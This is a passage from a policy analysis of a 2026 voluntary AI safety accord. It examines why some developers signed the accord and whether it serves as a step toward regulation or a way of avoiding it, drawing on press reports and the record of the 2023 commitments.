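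Authorship is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any company drafts a pledge it doesn't intend to sign. A company may also write a pledge because it already wants that kind of pledge, in which case authorship isn't a separate reason to join. Authorship isn't necessary for joining either, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU code without controlling its text, and a rival's chief executive drafted the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon might have disliked signing a competitor's document, but Google competes with Meta at least as directly.

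The test is also small, because only about ten companies had a realistic chance to sign several of these pledges. Three of them signed everything, so the comparison rests mostly on Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. With four explanations and five companies, some of the matches are probably accidental. The evidence best supports the conclusion that developers object to particular terms, and that a legal benefit attracts companies that would otherwise have had no reason to sign.

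### A first step or a substitute for a law?

Zuckerberg told reporters the Accord was "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Amodei, who had argued for slowing the development of the most powerful models, also called it a start. The text partly supports them, because it allows that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

On this reading, the Accord is modest because an agreement that both Amodei and Musk would sign within days could not contain much that either of them disliked. It can become stricter later, and the December deadlines are a small sign that it might. Lawmakers could also build on it, as those in California and the EU built on the safety frameworks that developers had already published.

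Critics see the Accord as a way of avoiding regulation. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it makes industry self-regulation the US government's official response to a run of AI safety failures. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

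The timing of events in the weeks before the Accord gives some support to the theory that companies back voluntary commitments to forestall regulation. In August 2026 the White House was considering a national AI regulator. Zuckerberg raised objections in a phone call with Trump, according to a Business Insider report summarised in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the people appointed should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. About six weeks later he was circulating a voluntary alternative.

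The threat of a regulator may have been weak, though, because industry would have run both of the versions under discussion, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. One model was FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. An AI regulator that copied FINRA closely would have differed from the Accord more in being compulsory than in who wrote its rules.

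If the Accord holds off a compulsory regulator, Microsoft and Amazon will be free riders, because they will benefit as much as the companies that signed. There is no evidence that they reasoned this way, but not signing would be sensible for a company that expected the other six to sign anyway.

In the meantime, Washington has produced other voluntary arrangements. That August, the administration, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the administration did not publish. According to the executive order behind it, quoted in Fortune (2026), the framework is not a mandatory licensing requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

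The record of the 2023 commitments also counts against the hopeful reading. Federal Times reported that they were meant to address risks immediately, ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress. More than three years later, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and Johnson told reporters after the Accord that the House's earlier proposals had become obsolete. The 2023 pledge called for outside checks without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Accord again leaves the choice of auditor to each company.

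The signatories may have had different motives for signing the same text. Amodei may have seen the Accord as a first step towards regulation, and Zuckerberg as a substitute for it. A bill that made the four layers compulsory would help to distinguish these motives. A company that sees the Accord as a first step should accept the bill, since it has already agreed to bear the cost and the law would make its rivals bear it too. A company that signed to avoid regulation would be more likely to oppose the bill, even if its terms were identical to the Accord's.
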